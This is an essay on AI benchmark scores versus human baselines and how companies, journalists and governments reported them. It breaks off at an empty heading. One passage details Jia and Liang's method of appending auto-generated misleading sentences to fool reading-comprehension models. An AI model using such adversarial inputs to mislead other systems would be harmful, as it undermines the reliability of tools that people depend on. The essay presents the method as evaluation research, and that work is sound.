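A reading test can do without judges if every answer is a phrase in the text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowd workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to mark the answers. A program then scores new answers in two ways. Exact match is the share that agree word for word with one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and words like "the". The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words:

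F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and somebody answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring "the", precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2, so the answer scores 67% on F1 and 0% on exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that most human "errors" were of this kind and not real disagreements about the answer.

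The human baseline came from crowd workers who were paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions every two minutes. For each question, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second worker's answer as the human attempt and compared it with the other workers' answers. Software was compared with all the answers, including the second worker's, so it had one more answer it could match.

In January 2018 two systems passed the human exact-match score of 82.304%. Microsoft's scored 82.650% and Alibaba's 82.44%, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). But no system beat the human F1 score of 91.22% until September, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In January, people's answers still overlapped more with the references, while the software reproduced the exact wording slightly more often, probably because it had trained on tens of thousands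 of crowd workers' answers and had learned where they tend to begin and end a phrase.

The human F1 score also depends on how it is measured. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing test, put it at 80.7% on SQuAD, about ten points below Rajpurkar and colleagues' figure. Against that baseline, software had passed the human score by mid-2017, when the best system scored 84.7%.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already tested whether a high score required understanding. They added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. To make one, their program took the question, changed its names, numbers and key words, invented an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar. For example, one paragraph mentions that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age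 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. When Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

When Jia and Liang chose the most damaging of up to five misleading sentences for each question, the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, largely because somebody is likely to make a mistake in five attempts. With one misleading sentence picked at random, which is a fairer comparison, the systems lost about 30 points and people lost 3.4.

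The systems that made the news in January 2018 did not exist when Jia and Liang ran this experiment, so nobody can infer from it how they would have done. But it had shown, six months earlier, that a program could get most SQuAD questions right by looking for a phrase near the right keywords. A claim that software read better than people needed more than a SQuAD score. (The opposite mistake is to cite such failures as if newer systems shared them, which Samuel Bowman warned against in his 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming*.)

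The next version of SQuAD included more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraphs did not answer. Systems passed its human baseline within ten months, by March 2019.

### SuperGLUE

By then researchers wanted a test that would last longer. *SuperGLUE* (2019) averaged scores on eight language tasks, and the best available system scored nearly 20 points below people. Its designers expected the gap to be hard to close, but it closed in 20 months. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), the Microsoft model of that name scored 89.9 against a human baseline of 89.8 at the end of December 2020, and a combination of several versions reached 90.3 a week later.

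| Task | People | DeBERTa, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Whether a writer is committed to a statement (CB) | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences (MultiRC) | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Filling in a name missing from a news summary (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 |
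| Whether a word means the same in two sentences (WiC) | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 |

People did better on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa had the higher average because of its nine-point lead on MultiRC, and without that task people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) ranked the systems again using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and people led DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6. The change came from two diagnostic tests that this calculation includes and the official average leaves out. On the eight tasks in the table, DeBERTa leads with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

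The answer key for MultiRC has mistakes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) cites a question about what changes an object's motion. The key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong, so a careful reader who treats them as the same answer will lose a point.

Tedeschi and colleagues found several other problems with the comparison. The systems answered the whole test, but on most tasks people answered a sample of 100 questions, which for BoolQ was 3% of the total. A human score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead on BoolQ. Some human baselines were majority votes, and others were averages of individual scores. Pay for the human test-takers ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, where systems beat people comfortably, to $23.75.

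Software can give right answers for the wrong reasons. In some tests that ask whether a second sentence follows from a first, a program can do surprisingly well by reading only the second, because the crowd workers who wrote it often created a contradiction by just adding a word such as "not". In a test of general knowledge, one system got 76% of questions right when they overlapped with its training data, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

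Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance. They conceded that they could not claim people were still better either, since nobody had yet compared people and machines under fair conditions. Their evidence supports this conclusion, because most of the faults they list lowered the human scores or inflated the machine scores, but nobody knows by how much.

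### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States take to qualify to practise. It scored 298 out of 400, which placed it in about the top 10% of test takers. A percentile is the share of a comparison group who scored lower, so the percentile for the same score can change greatly if the group changes.

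In his 2024 paper *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez examined the comparison group behind the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. The figure appeared to rest on February results from Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many who take it in February have already failed once. February test-takers score lower on average, so any given score ranks higher among them.

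| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | not given |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are approximate because Martínez had to make statistical assumptions to get them. He reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but had doubts about how the essays were marked. GPT-4 passed the exam whichever comparison is used. But the last row is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use it in place of a lawyer, because it compares GPT-4 with people who passed the exam, as practising lawyers have. In that row, GPT-4 was average overall and weak at the written part, which is closest to a lawyer's work.

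Even a correct percentile would have been evidence mainly of exam performance, and lawyers spend little of their time answering multiple-choice questions. The Stanford brief for policymakers made a similar argument about GPQA, a benchmark of science questions.

### Testing on work tasks

The re-tests of 2017 to 2023 are poor evidence of what AI can do today, because the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those the re-tests examined. The programs that Jia and Liang fooled could only pick a phrase out of a paragraph, whereas leading models now carry out engineering projects that take hours. The re-tests are still a useful guide to what can go wrong when people measure AI, and developers have since built tests that avoid some of those faults.

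OpenAI introduced one of these, GDPval, in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed each task to provide the human version. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the human's work with the model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or rate them equal.

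The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Because ties count in the model's favour, 50% on this measure is slightly below parity. If two equally skilled professionals competed and a tenth of their comparisons were ties, each would win or tie 55% of the time. The 2026 score is far above parity, so on these tasks the graders clearly preferred the model's work or thought it just as good.

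GDPval fixes several of the earlier faults. Professionals judge a finished piece of work instead of a single sentence, and the human baseline comes from experienced people doing their own job. However, the model gets complete instructions and all the necessary files at the start, and it submits its work once. In a real job, people often have to find out what the client wants and then revise. A win rate also counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous error equally if each loses one comparison.

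In programming, complete instructions measurably improve models' results. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with the task descriptions in two widely used benchmarks. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, keeping the underlying problem and its solution the same. Seven models solved about 40% of the rewritten tasks on average, down 6.4 percentage points from about 47% of the originals, and the ranking of the models changed. For bug fixes, describing how the program ought to behave raised the share solved by about eight points, while giving the steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. The seven models did not include the strongest of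 2026, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

Another way to avoid artificial tasks is to count successes in actual use. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, did this for the AI agents that the company's own researchers use. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Within that 46% average, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

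This success rate measures agents on actual work, which no benchmark can do. But it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. As researchers learn what the agents do well, they may hand over more suitable tasks, which would raise the rate, or more ambitious ones, which would lower it. The doubling from March to October could therefore overstate or understate the agents' improvement. The figure also comes from a company whose staff know the technology unusually well, and a law firm or hospital might have a very different success rate. It isn't a claim of human parity, since it doesn't measure how often a person would have succeeded.

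### From test scores to results in use

GDPval and OpenAI's internal count are unusual in how closely they follow real work. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 paper from a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Its 29 expert reviewers found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without them, a small lead may be due to chance, as with Microsoft's 0.1-point lead over its transcribers on Switchboard. About half tried to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or widely accepted definition. This problem is harder to fix, and a precise score for "reasoning" is of little use to someone who can't tell what the test counts as reasoning.

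The Oxford-led team judged benchmarks by their design. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, started from the other end, with 28 documented cases of AI systems in education, healthcare, software engineering and law that did well on tests and disappointed in use. They attribute the failures to three causes:

- The test measured a stand-in for what mattered. Coding assistants with high scores for working code produced security flaws in about 40% of their solutions.
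- The test measured performance at one moment. Students who finished exercises faster with AI help often did not retain more or do better later without it.
- An average hid failures for some groups or places, which is the subgroup gap under another name.

A collection of failures can show how a good score misleads, but the frequency is unknown because nobody has counted the systems that worked as well as their scores suggested. Several of the cases also involve older prediction software, such as a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, although Mondal and Bhardwaj's argument is about generative AI.

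*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) directly measures the gap between test and use with current models. It gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The models could test their work on some examples, but hidden cases determined their final scores. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result, so the scores are not percentages of human ability. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6.

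For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could score the same finished work on both the provided and the hidden cases. On average, it scored 18 points lower on the hidden ones. They also asked each model to forecast both scores from the log of its run. The predicted gap was 5.5 points, about a third of the actual one. This miscalibration has practical consequences if people rely on an agent to report when its work is ready.

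The size of the gap depends on the tasks. In two tasks, the provided examples deliberately came from a different setting than the hidden cases, such as other machines or regions. Excluding those two tasks, the average gap was 12 points. On the nine tasks where the provided and hidden cases were of the same kind, the average was about 11 points, and on five of them the gap was 3 points or less. Cole and colleagues had also rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary engineering work.

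Scores fell from the provided cases to the hidden ones, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, as with the new ImageNet photographs. One exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose score fell by 35 points. It ranked eighth but would have ranked fifth on the provided cases alone. In software engineering, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones.

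More checking did not help. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour after they had finished, and told some of them to keep a change only if it did better on the provided cases. The agents given this instruction were more likely to leave their work unchanged, but their hidden scores were no higher than the other agents'. They were testing against the same cases as before, which did not include the conditions under which their work failed.

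## How companies and the press reported the figures

Most people learn of a benchmark result from a company's announcement, or from a news story based on it, rather than from the paper. The announcement and the story both leave out details. Comparing them with the paper shows which details the company and the press each omitted. It can't show what readers came to believe, because some discount a bold headline and others remember only the headline.

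### Microsoft's speech announcement of October 2016

Microsoft claimed that its software transcribed telephone calls as well as professionals did. Within about a day, the claim passed from researchers to a company writer and then to journalists.

In the original version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues compared the software with professional transcribers on two sets of calls. On the Switchboard calls, between strangers, both had a word error rate (WER) of 5.9%, though the software made about a dozen fewer errors. On the CallHome calls, between friends and relatives, the software's rate was 11.1% and the transcribers' was 11.3%. Because the human rate nearly doubled from the first set to the second, Xiong and colleagues wrote that "a single number is inappropriate to cite".

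The next day, Allison Linn, a staff writer, opened a post on Microsoft's blog by announcing software that could pick out the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". The only figure she cited was the 5.9% error rate on Switchboard, and she did not mention CallHome. The researchers claimed parity on CallHome too, but leaving it out hid how much the error rate depends on who is talking. The software made about one error for every 17 words on Switchboard, where strangers talk, and one for every 9 on CallHome, where friends and relatives do.

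Linn also treated "professional transcriptionists" and "a person" as the same baseline. Those transcriptionists had worked at commercial speed from short clips. A few months later, IBM's more careful transcribers made far fewer errors on CallHome.

The post did include limits. One subheading was "Parity, not perfection", and Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the speech group, listed problems his team was still working on: background noise, telling several speakers apart, and handling voices of every age, accent and ability. The post was more informative on this point than the paper, whose conclusions mention none of these problems. But the list came near the end, after about two dozen short paragraphs, and Linn presented it as future work rather than as a limit on her opening claim.

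The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) appeared the same day and did not name any test. It repeated the warning about noise but left out the one about age, accent and ability. It also said the software had learned from both sounds and images, apparently a misreading of Linn's general explanation of neural networks.

Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity* did not name a test either. It claimed that the system could recognize words as accurately as two people in conversation might understand each other, which nobody had measured. It also made fun of the software for often leaving out the word "I". According to the paper, the human transcribers left it out more often than the software did, 34 times versus 26 on Switchboard and 73 versus 44 on CallHome.

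Other journalists looked more closely. Tom's Hardware added "Sort Of" to the headline of *Microsoft's Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity*, gave the results for both sets of calls, and pointed out that people and software made similar numbers of errors but of different kinds. On CallHome, the software wrote a wrong word 6.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the transcribers, who left out more words. Tom's Hardware argued that a machine's transcript could therefore confuse readers more, even at the same error rate. The worry was reasonable, but visitors who played Stolcke and Droppo's guessing game in 2017 could hardly tell the two kinds of transcript apart.

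| | Switchboard result | CallHome result | Trouble with noise | Trouble with accent, age or ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Microsoft's post | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The Next Web | figure only, no test named | no | yes | no |
| Popular Science | figure only, no test named | no | no | no |
| Tom's Hardware | yes | yes | no | no |

Each of these five documents left out something important, and including the numbers did not guarantee an accurate story. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016) had a careful headline and gave both human error rates, but it described 5.9% as the rate "for transcribers" and 11.3% as the rate for open-ended conversations, as if only one of them were a human rate. *Microsoft AI Beats Humans at Speech Recognition* (Adhikari, 2016) gave both rates correctly, but its headline presented a difference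 of a dozen words as a victory. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016) had the boldest headline, and its story opened by suggesting the end of stenography as a job.

### How later announcements used the result

In 2017, Linn began another post on Microsoft's blog, about software that reads, by telling readers that the company's researchers had already built systems that could match people at identifying images and recognising the words in a conversation. She gave these two disputed results as background and did not name the test behind either.

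When Microsoft reached an error rate of 5.1% that year, its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, wrote a more careful announcement. In his post on Microsoft's research site, he named Switchboard in the first sentence and explained that other researchers had measured a stricter human baseline. He listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and languages with little training data as unsolved problems. The chip company NVIDIA repeated this list almost word for word in its own short account. But Huang did not mention CallHome, on which IBM had found its own software much less accurate than careful transcribers.

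In January 2018, the Associated Press article *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O’Brien, 2018) stated as fact that machines had "bested people" in an image-recognition competition in 2015 and a speech-recognition competition in 2017, though it added that they were still easy to trick. Researchers had measured the human scores separately, so the machines had not competed against people in either case.

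### The reading test in January 2018

O'Brien was writing about SQuAD, the test in which every answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Software from Alibaba and Microsoft had recently scored slightly higher than people on exact match, but people still scored higher on F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers.

Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, stated in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* that the score was for exact match, but it also quoted the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Bloomberg's story, which Fortune ran as "Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do", left out the words "exact match", as did CNN's story, which the local television station WTKR republished as *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018). Readers of these stories had no hint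 that people might score higher on a different measure.

Journalists also added to the claim. CNN reported that Luo Si "acknowledged" that many workers would probably lose their jobs, but the only supporting quotation was about "decreasing the need for human input". Newsweek's headline, preserved in Georgia Tech's web listing *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans*, added that this put millions of jobs at risk. The World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018) said that an AI had scored higher than "a human participant", but the human score combined the answers of many crowd workers.

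Microsoft's own staff gave some of the clearest warnings. In the 2017 post on machine reading, the researcher Furu Wei had said that matching people on SQuAD would not mean a system could read and comprehend like a person. When the result arrived, Microsoft's news site ran a headline about an AI that could answer questions about a document "as well as a human". This described the test more accurately than "better than humans at reading", but it left out that the answer had to be a phrase in the document. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, wrote on LinkedIn that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do.

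Corrections came quickly. AceReader's *Artificial Intelligence and Reading Comprehension* lists a Washington Post headline from 16 January, which added that the models had "still got a ways to go", and one from the next day denying that machines read better than people. O'Brien described a question about which Carolina Panthers player had made the most interceptions, which Microsoft's system got wrong because it did not treat seven as more than four. He also quoted the computer scientist Michael Littman, who argued that software cannot do better than people on a test where people decide what is correct. This is a little too strong, since a program can agree with the answer key more often than a typical person does, but the test could not have shown that a program read better than the people who wrote the key.

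The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published the most thorough correction, *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?*, on 30 January 2018. It quoted the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, who explained that the human evaluation was there to check the quality of the questions, not the ability of the people. In one example, a vague question lowered the human score because two people answered "Scottish Parliament building" and a third answered "Edinburgh". Full Fact called the result an academic milestone, not a practical one. However, Alibaba had used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers during its annual shopping festival, although it gave no figures on how often the answers were right.

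The record of this episode contains bold claims, careful ones and a detailed correction two weeks later. It doesn't show how many people read each, or whether those who saw the first headlines also saw the correction.

### Nature's headline and Melanie Mitchell's reply

In April 2024 the journal Nature ran a story headlined "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", which also called for new benchmarks. The article made the weaker claim that AI systems "very nearly match or exceed" people at tasks including reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics. Its source was the 2024 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the index, has a page with the more cautious title *AI Now Beats Humans at Some Basic Tasks, Report Finds*.

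The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), objected that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. A benchmark called "reading comprehension" is named after what its designers hope it measures. Mitchell gave four reasons why a high score might mislead:

- The system may have seen the test questions during training.
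- It may have seen similar questions and learned patterns that work only on those.
- It may use a shortcut. One program that classified photographs of skin tumours relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours more often did.
- A score that predicts how a person will do in everyday life may not predict the same for a machine.

These are possible explanations for a high score, and Mitchell did not measure how much each had inflated the scores in Nature's graph. Her reply shows that the headline did not follow from the evidence, but it could still have been true. In 2026, AI systems do many of the tasks in question far better than they did in 2024. The call for new benchmarks has held up well. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark design as obsolete because the best models now score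 too close to the top on written questions that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours.

### Exaggeration in medical papers and press releases

Single cases can't show how common exaggeration is. For medical imaging, there is a systematic count. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, searched for studies published between 2010 and June 2019 that compared deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, with expert clinicians. They found 81 studies that were not randomised trials. A news summary from PacMedRx gives the main results:

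- Three-quarters claimed that the AI did at least as well as clinicians.
- Nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers followed patients forward in time instead of using old records.
- Six took place in a real clinical setting.
- 58 had a high risk of bias because of how the researchers had designed them.
- 31 called for further prospective studies or trials.

About 61 of the 81 studies, or three-quarters, made the claim. Even if they included all six studies done in real settings, about 55 of them, or nine in ten, took place outside ordinary clinical work. At least 30 of the 61 did not call for further trials. In this case, the overstatement began in the research papers, before press officers or journalists were involved. Nagendran and colleagues warned that such language leaves studies "susceptible to being misinterpreted by the media and the public". The BMJ included this warning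 in its press release, which Medical Xpress republished as *Concerns over 'exaggerated' study claims of AI outperforming doctors* (2020).

A claim of parity in one of these papers could still be correct, since a retrospective study can be accurate. The count shows only that researchers made the claim far more often than they tested it in practice. The pattern extended beyond comparisons with clinicians. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, found that 98% were retrospective and only 77 tested their systems on outside data. A later review, *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, found 15 studies, all retrospective and none conducted in a working clinic.

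Other researchers have traced exaggeration from papers through press releases to the news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

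| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal results to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
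| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

For claims about causes and animal studies, the pattern was nearly the same both times. Journalists mostly exaggerated when the press release had already done so. One likely reason, described in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, is that journalists with fewer staff and more stories to write often reuse a release without checking it. The link for advice disappeared in the second study. Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because they counted a sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration if the paper had not included one.

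These are correlations, and people may simply be more inclined to exaggerate some findings than others. In both British studies, exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to make the news, although a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that they were about 1.5 times as likely to. Caveats did not seem to discourage journalists either. In the 2011 sample, 69% of releases with a caveat about cause got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, but few releases had one. Press officers also seem able to improve. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstated causal claims became less common after the first study.

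None of these press-release studies was about AI, and a company promoting its own product may behave differently from a university. Microsoft's speech result does fit the pattern, because the company's post used the words "as well as a person" before news reports did. The counts are also weak evidence of what readers believed. Bratton and colleagues mention an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish between phrases such as "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with", so some of the exaggeration counted in these studies may have made no difference to readers.

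### Announcements since 2024

Companies that sell language models usually announce them with a table of benchmark scores, which now more often compares the model with competitors' models than with people. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, examines how companies choose these numbers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, compared with 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, and the other models had not. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, cutting its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed the method for its own model but did not make clear that the others had used a different one.

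Anthropic said Claude 3 Opus had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". The model scored about 50% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, compared with 65% for experts. Anthropic also compared the model with a year-old version of GPT-4, although a newer version did better than Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, since competitors often update their models without publishing new scores. From his own use, he thought Claude 3 was in fact slightly better. He thinks specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct, and that the problem is the broader claims companies base on them.

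Reporting choices can also make a model look less capable. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students with five stages of planning a biological attack. With its help, the experts did better at all five stages and the students at three, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. OpenAI had treated the stages as five separate questions and set a stricter threshold for each, a standard precaution against chance findings. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that combining them gives a significant result for experts. A policymaker who read only OpenAI's conclusion could have underestimated the risk.

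Companies still compare their systems with people. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that solved about 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, while physicians solved about 20%. Chance could explain the 0.1-point gap in the speech result, but not a gap of 65 points. However, the physicians had to work without their usual aids, such as colleagues and reference books. The comparison is useful for judging unaided diagnosis, but a hospital would want to know how the system compares with physicians who can look things up, or how much it helps them. Published puzzle cases also nearly always involve a real and unusual disease, so they can't show how often the system would suspect one in a patient with an ordinary headache.

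Short news reports may also misstate results from the measures that are replacing the old benchmarks. Results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, are usually given as the share of comparisons that a model "wins or ties". A journalist who leaves out "or ties" reports every tie as a win.

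## How the figures entered government reports and decisions

Government reports quoted some of the figures that companies and university laboratories had announced. But an official may cite an error rate to show that a technology is improving quickly, without anyone using it to approve a product. Public records contain many such quotations, and they seldom show which figure, if any, changed a decision.

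### The White House and ImageNet

In October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI and the policies it might require. To show how progress had surprised experts, the council cited ImageNet, where the best system's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. In the covering letter, two of President Obama's senior advisers wrote that machines had surpassed humans at "some aspects of image recognition" and would do so at more and more tasks.

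The council noted that the 5% applied to "one error measure" and named the measure in a footnote. It did not mention that the number came from one annotator, though by then the best system's lead was larger than the margin of error.

The council warned mostly about what people might infer from the result. It wrote that even the best models can fail unpredictably, and that some would confidently name an object in a picture that looks like random noise to a person. In another footnote it recalled Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would win at chess within a decade, though this took 40 years. The council called it "tempting but incorrect" to assume that a machine that can do one task has much broader abilities.

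The council used the figure to support its recommendations that officials track milestones in AI and that the government fund more research, with priority for basic research. The human baseline hardly mattered for those purposes, because a fall in the error rate from 26% to 3.5% in four years is fast whether people get 5% wrong or 3%. On self-driving cars, the council relied on other evidence. It described test sites, a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers, and rules that would allow more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

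A follow-up White House report on AI and the economy repeated the forecast that machines would exceed human performance on more tasks. When TOP500, a supercomputing website, covered a White House report that cited the same fall in image errors, it told readers that such progress would enable self-driving cars, medical diagnostics and threat identification. The council had warned against leaps like this one, from labelled photographs to medical diagnosis.

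### The House of Lords in 2018

In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made a similar claim in *AI in the UK* (2018) but gave no figure. The committee wrote that new techniques had let machines "consistently replicate human abilities", such as recognising objects and faces. It named no test, so readers could not check which people the machines had matched, or on what task. "Consistently" was also too strong, given the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found that year in commercial face-analysis programs. The committee was more careful about emotion-recognition software, writing only that companies "have claimed" human or near-human results.

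The committee described two earlier "AI winters", when interest collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and advised caution about the current excitement. Two witnesses accused scientists of exaggerating AI's potential in order to win grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but held researchers responsible for making their work clear.

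Even so, the committee urged the National Health Service (NHS) to make the most of AI. According to Hospital Management, the committee quoted the Royal College of Radiologists, which argued that AI could replace one in every two human readers in breast screening. A general statement about recognising objects could not support this claim about readiness for a specific job.

The bodies that advise the NHS have asked for more evidence than a good test score. The Royal College of Pathologists describes a meeting about at least 20 AI tools that radiologists were using to find abnormalities on chest X-rays. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, had given the tools provisional approval but withheld full approval because there was too little evidence on costs and benefits. Participants at the meeting also wanted a full evaluation to confirm the accuracy of the tools, which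 hospitals were already using.

### The AI Index

Stanford University's AI Index, which is written partly for policymakers, regularly compares the performance of AI systems with that of people. Vanessa Parli, a member of its steering committee, cautioned in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that near-perfect scores did not mean most AI tools worked the way people wanted.

The chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 11 benchmarks and uses a common scale:

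relative performance = best system's score / human baseline × 100%

On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions, the best system scored 93% and experts scored 81.2%, which puts the system at about 115% of the human level. (The 65% expert score mentioned earlier is for the full set of questions.) On OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, the best system completed 66.3% of tasks and people completed about 72%, which puts the system at 92% of the human level. A policymaker could easily take 92% to mean that the system is nearly ready, although it failed a third of the tasks.

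The scale also makes tests hard to compare, because a higher line on the chart may just mean that the human baseline was lower. People get about 95% on ImageNet, so a perfect system could reach only 105% there, but it could reach 123% on GPQA Diamond.

The report's editors warn that the chart may not capture everything real-world deployment requires. To show how test conditions can matter, they note that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in one simulated benchmark but at 12% of real household tasks.

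Next to the chart, the edition's editors write that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in 2025. Later in the chapter, they report that the best model in February 2026 solved 76.8% of the problems. The "close to 100%" figure is probably a percentage of the human baseline, but readers could think AI had solved nearly every problem.

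The other figure makes benchmarks look worse than they may be. The editors report that up to 42% of the questions in widely used tests are invalid, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of their chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of correct alarms among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious, not the share of invalid questions in the whole test. The numbers don't work as percentages of 50, since 9%, 23% and 31% of 50 are not whole numbers. They do work as counts, since 42 out of 50 is 84%, the highest precision that the editors report for the method. Most likely, then, 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions in GSM8K were faulty, which doesn't show how many of the other questions were.

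### The International AI Safety Reports

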